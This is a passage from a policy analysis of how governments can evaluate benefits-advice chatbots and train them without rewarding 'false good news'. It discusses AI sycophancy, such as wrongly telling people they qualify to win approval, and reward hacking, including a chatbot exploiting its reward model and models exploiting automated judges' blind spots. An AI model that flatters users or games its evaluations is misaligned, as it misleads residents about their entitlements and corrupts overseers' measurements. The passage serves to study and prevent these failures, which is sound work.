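An agency can check an assistant's answers or track what happens to the people who receive them. Checking answers is faster, and several governments already do it. Tracking outcomes can reveal problems that a reviewer would miss, but the results arrive late and don't show some of the worst mistakes.

### Expert scoring

Expert-scored accuracy is the share of answers that trained reviewers judge correct against official rules. The Canada.ca Experience Office scored answers to about 30 percent of the 7,851 questions in its trials this way. In the third trial, staff from four partner departments each scored answers to at least a quarter of the questions about their own content. These staff were likely to know the rules, and they also found instructions on their own pages that weren't in plain language.

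Experts can estimate an assistant's accuracy by checking a fairly small random sample of its answers. If 90 percent of 400 randomly chosen answers are correct, the true figure is probably between 87 and 93 percent, whether the assistant has answered 10,000 questions or 10 million. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each answer, the whole sample takes about 67 hours. That is far more expensive than collecting thumbs-up ratings, but cheap for a national service. However, 400 answers are too few to show how accurate the assistant is on each of 50 topics, and the sample may miss a rare but serious error.

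Experts can also score the answers given to groups who leave few ratings. In Canada's second trial, experts scored 94 answers in 22 languages other than English and French and found roughly the same mix of good and bad answers as in the two official languages.

The Government Digital Service's (GDS) six criteria for GOV.UK Chat, described earlier, are meant to give reviewers a shared definition of a good answer. Completeness is especially useful for eligibility advice, because it catches answers that leave out a condition. The relevance criterion also covers how often the assistant answers and whether it handles out-of-scope questions correctly. Without that check, an assistant could raise its accuracy by refusing all the hard questions. But reviewers applying these criteria treat GOV.UK as correct, so if a page oversimplifies a tax rule, an answer that repeats the mistake will pass.

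GDS applies the criteria through three kinds of evaluation. Automated tests compare the output of each new version with prepared answers. Specialists read real conversations, and teams including the UK's AI Security Institute try to provoke bad answers. Finally, software monitors the live service and flags possible problems for staff to review. The automated tests take few enough resources that GDS can run them on every change, while reading conversations can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for.

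An expert score is useful only if the experts are asked to judge the right thing. DWP typically audited about 480 disability assessment reports a month from each contract area, enough for a reliable percentage. But the National Audit Office notes that these audits did not assess the quality of the assessment or the decision. A supplier could also raise its score without improving its answers if it chose which conversations the experts saw.

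### Test questions with known answers

Before any resident uses an assistant, a team can test it with questions whose answers are already known. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat evaluation*, the project's technical documentation, describes datasets that pair each input with an expected output. These tests take hours and need no personal data, but someone has to update the answers whenever the rules change.

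For some questions, a calculator can supply the correct answers. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* has models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 American households and compares their results with those from PolicyEngine's own software. On September 30, 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, matched 95.0 percent of the software's results exactly.

Public Benefits Bench is closer to the work of a government assistant. It has 459 questions about SNAP, covering all 50 states and two territories. Each question has a rubric that lists the points a good answer should cover. SNAP policy experts validated the rubrics, which contain 2,931 points in total, and a model's score is the share of points it gets. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 76.93 percent, on the 230 questions that Vals AI uses for its public rankings. The top score was similar on Vals AI's *Immigration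 Bench*, which has 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law, at 75.44 percent on October 28.

GPT-6 Sol was the best model at calculating benefits, but it scored only 57 percent on Public Benefits Bench and came 40th out of 50. An agency that chose a model for its arithmetic might therefore get one that gives poor advice.

A score of 77 percent doesn't mean that 77 of every 100 people would get a correct answer. In one published example, the question was how long unused benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri. The model's answer described the two methods that federal rules allow, noted that it couldn't confirm which one Missouri used, and recommended planning for the stricter one. That advice was safe, but the answer got only three of five points. Vals AI weights every point equally, so a missing detail can lower the score as much as a misleading statement about eligibility.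 It hopes to classify questions by how much is at stake.

Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes per question to get the leading score, while GOV.UK Chat averaged under 11 seconds.

In June 2026, Vals AI published a study that tested 12 models with and without web search, in single replies and in longer conversations. Another model played the SNAP client.

| Average score | No web search | Web search |
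|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Allowing a conversation raised the average score by about 24.5 points, while web search alone added 4.5. Vals AI attributes the gain from conversation to models asking follow-up questions. If that is right, an agency that tests only single replies could miss a serious loss of quality, such as the drop in follow-up questions when Meta trained chatbots on heart reactions.

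But the simulated client may have caused part of the gain. In the Missouri example, the client's background notes read much like a marking scheme, and the client asked the follow-up questions. Real residents may be less helpful. Some people in the Canadian trials didn't answer the assistant's clarifying questions, apparently because they hadn't scrolled far enough to see them.

The format of a test also affects the score. Gosciak and colleagues gave 89 SNAP questions to a chatbot built by Nava, a company that works on public services. It got 85 percent right when it chose from a list of answers and 76 percent when it wrote its own.

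Developers can easily inflate test scores if they can see the questions and train on them, so some questions should stay secret. Agencies would also benefit from sharing tests. In *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, Ponak describes agencies running their own evaluations with no common format or place to compare results. Ponak also reports a pilot set of 30 SNAP questions that others could build on.

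### Automated judges

Experts can't read every answer, so GDS and Vals AI also use language models as judges. A judge compares an answer with the official source or a rubric and marks it right or wrong. This takes seconds and costs little, but someone has to check that the judge is accurate.

Vals AI's judge agreed with SNAP experts on 80.6 percent of 124 rubric points. The judge rejected 15 points that the experts had passed and accepted 7 that the experts had failed. The error rate was about 18 percent in both directions.

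With those error rates, even a perfect assistant would score only about 82 percent, so the leading model may be better than its 77 percent suggests. An assistant that was right 95 percent of the time would score about 79 percent. Of every 100 points, the judge would mark about 21 wrong, and 17 of those would be false alarms. An agency can correct the overall figure:

share correct = (judge's pass rate − 0.18) ÷ (0.82 − 0.18)

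The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on new answers, and 124 points are too few to measure its error rates precisely. A judge like this is better for flagging answers for expert review than for reporting an accuracy figure. A model trained to satisfy the judge could also learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Regular expert checks on a random sample of answers would help reveal this.

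### Test callers

Auditors in the United States and Canada have tested human tax advisers by posing as taxpayers. An agency can test an assistant the same way by sending scripted questions through the public website. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) audited chatbots that American states use in running benefits programs. They argue that agencies have a legal duty to carry out such checks, and that the checks are feasible because the Internal Revenue Service has long evaluated its phone help line.

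Test callers get the same service as the public, including any filters, refusals and recent changes to the instructions. America.gov's answer about the 2020 election changed within a day, so an agency that ran the same script every morning would notice such a change quickly.

The method could also test directly whether an assistant gives people false good news. Some callers could ask neutrally whether a pensioner with £36,000 of taxable income must repay a heating payment. Others could give the same facts but add that repaying it would be a disaster. If the second group were told more often that no repayment was due, the assistant would be adjusting its answers to people's hopes. No government is known to have published such a test.

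Experts need time to write and check the test scripts, but software can then run them at little cost. If the supplier learns the scripts, it can fix the assistant's answers to them and leave similar answers wrong, so testers need to keep changing the details.

### From a good answer to a useful one

An accurate assistant helps only if people use it and act on what it tells them. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of the caseworkers used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, roughly one a week, and use declined over time. The chatbot's answers were at a 10th to 12th grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade.

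The caseworkers' opinions were mixed. The pilot used the Net Promoter Score, the percentage of people who would recommend a product minus the percentage who are detractors. The score was 11, with 40 percent promoters, so about 29 percent were detractors.

The headline result, a relative increase of about 40 percent in caseworkers' accuracy, comes from the separate randomized trial described earlier, in which the chatbot raised the share of questions they answered correctly from 49 to about 70 percent. The pilot measured whether people used and liked the chatbot, but its findings on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier were inconclusive.

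Neither study measured whether more clients received benefits. Gosciak and colleagues explain that such outcomes are far removed from a chatbot's answer and can be affected by many other things. For example, a caseworker may correctly tell a client that they don't qualify. Most outcome measures have this problem.

### What happened after the advice

**Agreement with the official decision** is the most direct outcome measure. If an assistant tells someone that they qualify, the agency checks whether their application succeeds. To do this, it must link the conversation to the application. Canada's AI Answers already displays a chat ID at the bottom of each conversation, and an application form could invite people to enter it. America.gov reportedly saves no conversations, so this check would not be possible there.

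The main difficulties would be building that connection and protecting people's privacy. The result would also take time. In January 2023, the median wait for a first decision on PIP, the British disability benefit, was just over 14 weeks, and 5 percent of claimants waited more than 31 weeks. By then, a team might have changed the assistant several times. A team could also raise the assistant's agreement rate by having it say yes only in the most obvious cases.

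**Payment errors** are overpayments and underpayments to people who already receive a benefit. An assistant can cause them by not telling someone to report a new job. Staff measure these errors by rechecking a sample of cases, which is expensive, but SNAP already does this. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture reports that almost 11 percent of SNAP payments contain errors.

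Most of those payment errors have nothing to do with a chatbot, so an agency would have to compare randomly chosen groups with and without the assistant. It would need about 15,000 cases in each group to reliably detect a fall from 11 to 10 percent in the share of cases with errors. An agency can also reduce payment errors by turning away people with complicated circumstances. SNAP tracks improper denials in a separate measure, and anyone judging an assistant by payment errors should look at both.

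**Overturned decisions** are official decisions that change after a review or appeal. Agencies already record them, so they are easy to count, but they can take months or years to appear. They mostly reflect officials' work rather than the assistant's. An assistant could also lower the number by discouraging people from appealing.

**Take-up** is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Chen and colleagues put unclaimed benefits in the United States at more than $228 billion a year. Take-up is a useful measure because it falls when people wrongly believe they don't qualify, even if none of them complains. But the agency has to estimate how many people are eligible, usually from surveys or tax records, and then wait months for applications and decisions. The fairest test would offer the assistant to some areas or households at random and compare how many people end up with the benefit.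 *The MyFriendBen Benefits Screener* (Chambers, 2026) examined whether a simpler tool, an online screener in Colorado and North Carolina, helped people learn about and access benefits. A team judged only on take-up could tell everyone to apply, leaving ineligible people and agency staff to deal with the failed claims.

Data on **completed tasks** is available much sooner. Website records can show within minutes whether someone signed in, booked an appointment or submitted a form after using the assistant. This measure works well when finishing the task is the person's real goal, but it works badly for eligibility questions, because people wrongly told they qualify also complete applications. In the earlier example, if everyone who was told yes applied, the lenient assistant would generate 700 applications and the accurate one 410.

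**Repeat contacts** occur when someone asks the same question again or phones the agency within, say, a week. They are easy to count if the agency can recognize the person across channels, which is difficult without an account. A second contact may mean that the first answer failed, or that it helped the person move on to the next step. Even without a second contact, the person may be dissatisfied. Van de Walle (2018), in *Explaining citizen satisfaction and dissatisfaction with public services*, warns that dissatisfied people don't always complain and that some give up on services they need. Returning to a service isn't good evidence of satisfaction either, because government services often have no competitor.

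**Calls avoided** have the same weakness, and agencies have a financial reason to like them. In Canada's first trial, 22 percent of people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office. In the second, 21 percent of those who tapped yes to "Was this helpful?" said the same. The second figure leaves out people who gave negative feedback, and only 77 percent of that trial's feedback was positive. If the 77 percent and the 21 percent refer to the same raters, about 16 percent of all raters in the second trial reported avoiding a call or visit.

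Both figures depend on what people report soon after the answer, when someone who received a convincing wrong answer may still believe they don't need to call. An agency could count actual phone calls instead, but that total also falls when people give up, which a team can cause by hiding the phone number. An avoided call is a good result only if the person got what they needed, so the agency should count avoided calls alongside completed tasks or correct answers.

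### Errors that leave no record

When an assistant wrongly tells people they don't qualify, they may never apply, so a team that relies on official records will see this error much less often than cases where the assistant wrongly tells people they do.

The accurate assistant in the earlier example told 410 people that they qualified, and 380 of them did. If all 410 apply, nobody else does, and officials decide correctly, 93 percent of the applications succeed. A very cautious assistant might say yes only to the 200 people who most obviously qualify. All of their applications would succeed, so it would get a perfect score, but it would also tell 200 eligible people that they don't qualify, ten times as many as the accurate assistant did.

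To find eligible people who were turned away, the agency has to look at answers that led to no application. It could randomly select 300 "no" answers from each assistant and ask experts to check whether the person qualified. The experts would expect to find about 10 eligible people in the accurate assistant's sample and 75 in the cautious assistant's. They would sometimes need to contact people for missing facts, such as their savings or household size, and some wouldn't reply. The review would still be much better than assuming an answer was right because no application followed.

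### When the official decision is wrong

Official decisions appear to be a flawed standard for comparison. The National Audit Office counted 262,590 initial PIP decisions from 2018 to 2022, or 12 percent, that were later changed in the claimant's favor. Some of these claimants had been refused, while others had been awarded too little.

In 60 percent of the cases that claimants won at tribunal hearings in 2022, the tribunal reversed the original decision on substantially the same facts. In another 32 percent, it relied on what the claimant or others said at the hearing. New written evidence accounted for only 1 percent.

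If officials got 12 percent of first decisions about a benefit wrong, an assistant that always gave the right answer would agree with them only 88 percent of the time. Training it to agree more often would teach it the officials' mistakes.

Waiting for appeals helps only partly, because many people never appeal. Claimants asked DWP to reconsider 522,440 of those initial PIP decisions, and it left 377,680 unchanged. In more than half of the unchanged cases, the claimant didn't appeal. Claimants won 72 percent of the cases that a tribunal decided. Those who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, but DWP is unlikely to have been right about all of them.

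Automated decisions can be a worse standard for judging an assistant. Ho and colleagues cite a system in Michigan that accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud and was wrong 93 percent of the time. An assistant judged by how closely it matched those accusations would have scored highest by wrongly accusing the same people.

When an assistant and an official disagree, an independent expert could review a sample of the cases without knowing which answer came from the assistant. The agency would also need to review some cases where the two agreed, since both could be wrong.

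### Scoring a stated probability

Many questions about eligibility don't have a certain answer, because the resident hasn't given every fact or because an official has to use judgment. An assistant could respond with a probability, such as "about an 80 percent chance", instead of a plain yes or "you may well qualify". The agency can then score the estimate with a standard method, known as the Brier score:

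score = (stated probability − result)²

The score is the squared difference between the assistant's estimate and the result, which is 1 if the claim succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. After an estimate of 80 percent, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is approved and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is refused. A refusal doesn't prove that the estimate was bad, since one in five claims with that estimate should fail. Only an average over many cases shows whether the assistant's estimates are good.

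This method removes the reward for exaggeration. For a person whose true chance of success is q, an assistant that states a probability of p will have an average score of:

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second part is zero only when the assistant states the true chance. If someone has a 30 percent chance, an honest estimate scores 0.21 on average, and an encouraging "80 percent" scores 0.46. Telling the person they have no chance would score 0.30, so the measure penalizes excessive caution too.

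The method would also rank the accurate assistant above the lenient one, reversing the order under approval ratings. Suppose both assistants state a 90 percent chance of eligibility instead of yes and a 10 percent chance instead of no, and the agency knows the true eligibility of all 1,000 people. The accurate assistant scores 0.05 and the lenient one 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 for an assistant that tells everybody they have a 40 percent chance.

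The agency wouldn't know the result for people who never applied, and some official decisions would be wrong. The score needs the same expert checks as any other measure based on decisions. Some residents might also misread "80 percent" as a promise. The assistant could record the number for scoring and explain the uncertainty in words, as long as the words matched the number.

### The measures compared

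| Measure | Data needed | Delay | Cost | Can it catch a false no? | How it can be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scoring | Saved conversations and current rules | Days to weeks | High per answer, moderate for a sample | Yes | Choosing easy answers for review |
| Test questions | Questions with verified answers | Hours | Moderate to create, low to run | Yes | Training on the questions |
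| Automated judges | Answers, official sources and expert checks | Minutes | Low | Yes, with errors | Exploiting the judge's blind spots |
| Test callers | Scripts with known answers | Hours to days | Low to moderate | Yes | Fixing only the scripted answers |
| Agreement with official decisions | Conversations linked to claims | Weeks to months | High to set up | Rarely | Saying yes only in obvious cases |
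| Payment errors | Rechecked benefit cases | Months | High | No, if the person never applied | Turning away complicated cases |
| Overturned decisions | Review and appeal records | Months to years | Low | Rarely | Discouraging appeals |
| Take-up | Estimate of who is eligible, and benefit records | Months or longer | High | Yes, in the total but not case by case | Telling everyone to apply |
| Completed tasks | Website or application records | Minutes to days | Low | No | Encouraging hopeless applications |
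| Repeat contacts | Records linked across channels | Days to weeks | Low to moderate | Rarely | Making it harder to ask again |
| Calls avoided | Phone records or users' reports | Minutes to weeks | Low | No | Hiding the phone number |
| Probability score | Stated probabilities and decisions | Weeks to months | Moderate to high | Only with expert checks on people who didn't apply | Giving low estimates to doubtful cases so they never apply |

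## How could ratings be used without rewarding false good news?

An agency that ignored ratings and measured only accuracy would miss problems that don't show up as wrong answers. Code for America worked on Wanda, the virtual assistant for New York's WIC program, which helps pregnant women and young children get food. Nearly half of the people who used Wanda thought they were starting an application. A reviewer could have marked every answer correct without noticing this. Officials may also overlook confusing terms because they use them every day, or a cold tone because they check only the facts.

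In 2019, USAGov, the federal government's public information service, watched nine people use its chatbot about scams. The participants found it very useful for learning where to report a scam, but less useful for working out whether something was a real scam or a rumor. The sessions also gave the team ideas for quick fixes, such as making replies easier to act on.

Both lessons came from closer research with users, and a thumbs-down alone would not have revealed either. An agency that keeps a rating button should therefore add a comment box. The button is still useful because it reaches far more people than a research session can and gives residents an easy way to object to a service that has no competitor.

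### Picking conversations for experts to read

The safest way to use a thumbs-down is to send the conversation to an expert, who decides whether the answer was wrong. That way, the assistant isn't rewarded for giving people false good news.

Complaints are a poor guide to errors, though. In the eligibility example, 85 percent of people told yes approve, compared with 45 percent of those told no. If all 1,000 people rated the accurate assistant, about 386 would give a thumbs-down, and only 4 percent of those would have received a wrong answer, slightly below the 5 percent error rate for all its answers. The complaints would include 11 of the 20 false nos, which is useful because those errors leave so few other traces, but only four or five of the 30 false yeses.

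Experts should therefore also read a random sample of all conversations and an extra sample of yes answers, about 7 percent of which are wrong. The random sample also shows them how typical the complaints are. Most complaints come from people who were told no, so experts who read only complaints might decide that the assistant refuses too harshly.

### Judging clarity and courtesy

An agency could replace "Was this helpful?" with separate questions about treatment and result, such as "Was this easy to understand?", "Was it respectful?" and "Was it the answer you hoped for?" It would use the first two to improve the wording, and the third to compare ratings from people who got equally welcome news. The official rules would still determine the decision and its conditions. For example, the agency could write two refusals that both state the savings limit, and keep the one that more people find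 clear.

People don't fully separate these judgments. The surveys of British disability claimants and the Konstanz experiment suggest that bad news can lower ratings of the information itself, and that warmth can make people feel they understood more. A short factual question, such as which savings count toward the limit, would test clarity better, because people can answer it correctly even if they dislike the result.

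### Choosing between equally accurate versions

An agency could also use ratings to break ties between versions of an assistant, but it has to establish that the versions are tied. If experts check 400 answers from each and both score 90 percent, the true difference could still be about 4 points in either direction. Narrowing that to 1 point would take about 6,900 answers from each version, or fewer if both answer the same test questions. A team that accepts a one-point drop in each of a dozen updates could also end up 12 points worse off, so it should compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the current one.

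Two versions can also have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes. Suppose a new version gives no false nos and 50 false yeses, while the accurate assistant gives 20 false nos and 30 false yeses. Both are right 95 percent of the time, but the new version's approval is 63 percent, compared with 61. If the agency used ratings to choose between them, it would pick the one that gives more false good news. It therefore needs to compare false yeses and false nos separately.

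It could also set limits that no gain in ratings can offset. For example, it might reject any version that wrongly tells more than 5 percent of ineligible people that they qualify, or more than 5 percent of eligible people that they don't. The lenient assistant tells half of the ineligible people that they qualify, so it would fail despite its 12-point lead in approval. But a limit alone would let an assistant with lower error rates get worse until it reached the limit, which is another reason to compare each new version with the current one.

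Han and colleagues recommend a similar rule for Meta's chatbots. Across ten models, their predictions of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual reactions. They still advise using the predictions to approve releases only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality, safety and following instructions.

### Including ratings in a training reward

Another Meta team, which builds chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided against training its models directly on predicted ratings. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. Models that predicted thumbs-up therefore favored long answers over questions. The team uses these predictions only as extra scores when it ranks possible answers to train on.

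An agency that still wanted to train on ratings could add a bonus, B, for correct answers:

reward = predicted rating + B if the answer is correct

For someone who isn't eligible, a correct no earns 0.45 + B and a false yes earns 0.85. The correct no earns more only if:

0.45 + B > 0.85, so B > 0.40

With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.3 would still let false yeses rise from 5 to 12.5 percent of answers to ineligible people, while a bonus of 0.5 would cut them to about 2 percent.

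The bonus has to be larger if the agency can't check correctness reliably. Suppose an automated judge, like the one Vals AI tested, misjudges 18 percent of both correct and wrong answers. Correct answers then get the bonus 82 percent of the time and wrong answers 18 percent, so B has to exceed 0.40 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.63. No bonus is large enough if the judge marks vague encouragement as correct. If "You may well qualify" earns a rating of 0.75 and also gets the bonus, it will always score higher than a plain no.

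Developers could instead compare each rating with the average for the same verdict:

adjusted rating = rating − average rating for that verdict

An average yes now scores 0.85 − 0.85 = 0, and an average no scores 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The assistant gains nothing by saying yes, but a false yes scores as well as a correct no, and a warmly worded false yes rated 0.90 would score 0.05. Correct answers therefore still need a bonus, but it only has to outweigh differences in wording.

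Comparing each rating with the average for people of the same true eligibility would account for ineligible people usually getting bad news, but it would not reduce the advantage of a false yes over a correct no. The adjustment subtracts the same number from the rating of either answer the assistant could give a person. The accurate assistant's average rating from ineligible people is 0.47, so a false yes scores 0.85 − 0.47 = 0.38 and a correct no scores 0.45 − 0.47 = −0.02. The gap is still 0.40.

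| | Rating alone | Rating plus a 0.5 bonus if correct | Compared with the same verdict | Compared with the same eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, told yes | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Eligible, told no | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Not eligible, told no | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Not eligible, told yes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.38 |

The verdict adjustment also depends on sorting the answers correctly. If someone asks whether they must repay a heating payment, "no" is the good news. If the software counted "You may well qualify" as a "no", that answer would score 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, and training would produce more answers like it.

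Even a bonus above 0.40 leaves a bias toward yes when the assistant can't be sure whether a person is eligible. If the chance of eligibility is q and the bonus is B, a yes earns 0.85 + qB on average and a no earns 0.45 + (1 − q)B. With a bonus of 0.5, yes earns more whenever q is above 10 percent. A bonus of 1 raises that threshold to 30 percent, and a bonus of 2 raises it to 40 percent. With the verdict adjustment, the threshold is 50 percent for any bonus.

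### Putting correctness first in training

Researchers have tried stricter ways to combine rewards, though not with ratings of a government assistant. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) multiplies a score for relying on the source documents by a score for accuracy, so a wrong answer earns nothing however closely it follows a document. If an agency multiplied ratings by correctness, a false yes would earn 0 and a correct no would earn 0.45. But answering yes would still earn more on average whenever the person had a better than 35 percent chance of being eligible.

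In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based checker to sort answers to math problems into correct and incorrect, then used a reward model to rank the answers within each group. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Simply blending the two signals tended to make training unstable.

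This design is promising because resident ratings could help the assistant choose among correct answers without making a wrong one look better than a right one. But the experiment's reward model scored math answers on quality, not on how much people liked them. Strict checkers can also reject good answers. The best rule-based checker in the study accepted no wrong answers but rejected almost a third of the correct ones.

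Developers also need to check how their software scales the rewards. *GDPO* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports better results from rescaling each reward separately before combining them. In the eligibility example, this rescaling would widen the 0.40 gap in ratings until it counted as much as the gap between right and wrong answers. Correctness would then need more weight than ratings, and a bonus that worked on the original scale might be too small.

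### Asking again when the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated outcomes instead of waiting for real ones before asking for ratings. They trained shopping chatbots on the preferences of simulated customers. The customers gave their judgment right after the conversation for one chatbot, and after learning more about how their decision had turned out for the other. The researchers then tested the chatbots with 200 real people.

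| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who chose to return the item | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out whether their purchases met their needs.

An agency could similarly tell simulated applicants that their claim had failed because of their savings, then ask them to rate the original advice. Under the earlier figures for ratings given after a decision, a false yes would earn 0.10 and a correct no 0.45. In uncertain cases, answering yes would earn more on average only if the person had a better than 47 percent chance of qualifying.

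This method is weaker at catching cases where the assistant wrongly tells people they don't qualify. People in the study who bought nothing received no new information, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had put them off a suitable product. A simulation could tell people what they had lost by not applying, but only if the agency already knew they were eligible. In that case, the agency could score the assistant's accuracy directly, and the ratings would mainly add information about how much each mistake mattered to people.

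### The cost of correcting sycophancy

Developers can also penalize sycophancy directly. Papadatos and Freedman did this by measuring signs of it inside the reward model:

new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty applied, best-of-N sampling using UltraRM reduced sycophancy instead of increasing it. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, which an agency that buys a commercial model may not have.

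Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model agree with false beliefs more often. In the eligibility example, the penalty for a false yes would be 0.40, the same as the minimum bonus. It would only keep false yeses at their original 5 percent. They have not tested the penalty, and they warn that training could teach the model to exploit errors in the software that detects agreement.

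Corrections can also backfire. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove the preference for agreement from several reward models. In one of them, the rate of giving in to a user's wrong suggestion fell from 50 to 36 percent on a general knowledge test but rose from 76 to 89 percent on math questions. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined five rewards, including resistance to pressure, use of evidence and factual correctness. This reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points, but without safeguards, training collapsed into short, hedged answers. An eligibility assistant that did the same might tell nearly everyone that they "may qualify".

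*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapted a scoring rule designed for surveys with no known right answer into a training reward. On one dataset, sycophancy fell from 23 to 4 percent and accuracy rose from 80 to 93 percent. But this reward would preserve a model's existing mistakes, such as giving the old figure for an income limit that changed last year.

The most serious drawback of training assistants to resist user pressure may be that they become less likely to correct their mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep correct answers when users objected without giving a reason. On a fact-checking test, the share of correct answers that one model abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given real evidence fell by 49 to 54 points.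 Training on both skills together helped, but every model still showed the trade-off on at least one of the four datasets.

An assistant with this problem might ignore a resident who later mentions that they receive Social Security, even if this changes the answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that models could resist pressure and still correct themselves when they had room to finish reasoning, though longer reasoning could make residents wait. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) recommends testing both abilities. An agency could do this with two follow-up messages. "Are you sure? I really need this money" shouldn't change the assistant's answer, but a new fact that affects eligibility should.

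### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is approval rising while accuracy scored by experts falls. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while the real value of customers' decisions dropped below zero.

Accuracy reviews take time, but software can track the share of yes answers every day. In the eligibility example, that share would rise from 41 to 70 percent if the accurate assistant became the lenient one. With 1,000 answers a month, a 5-point rise would probably not be due to chance, but a new rule or a different group of applicants could explain it. The agency can rule out those explanations by running the same test cases every week, because their correct answers change only when the rules do.

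Other signs include fewer clarifying questions, more phrases such as "you may well qualify", and more refused claims among people the assistant had told they qualified. A growing gap between ratings given right after the chat and ratings given after the decision would also be worrying.

An unusually good score can also be a sign that a model has learned to exploit the reward. Version 12 of the chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel* beat the previous version 70.7 percent of the time on a reward-model measure based on public users' conversations, but only 43.7 percent of the time on one based on internal conversations. After release, one measure of usage fell 2.9 percent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent, or a wide gap between the two measures, as a warning of this problem.

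Before each release, an agency should decide which results would make it restore the previous version and who can order the change. Otherwise, it may be tempted to explain away a rise in false yeses because residents like the new version. OpenAI similarly set aside its testers' doubts about GPT-4o when the user ratings looked good.
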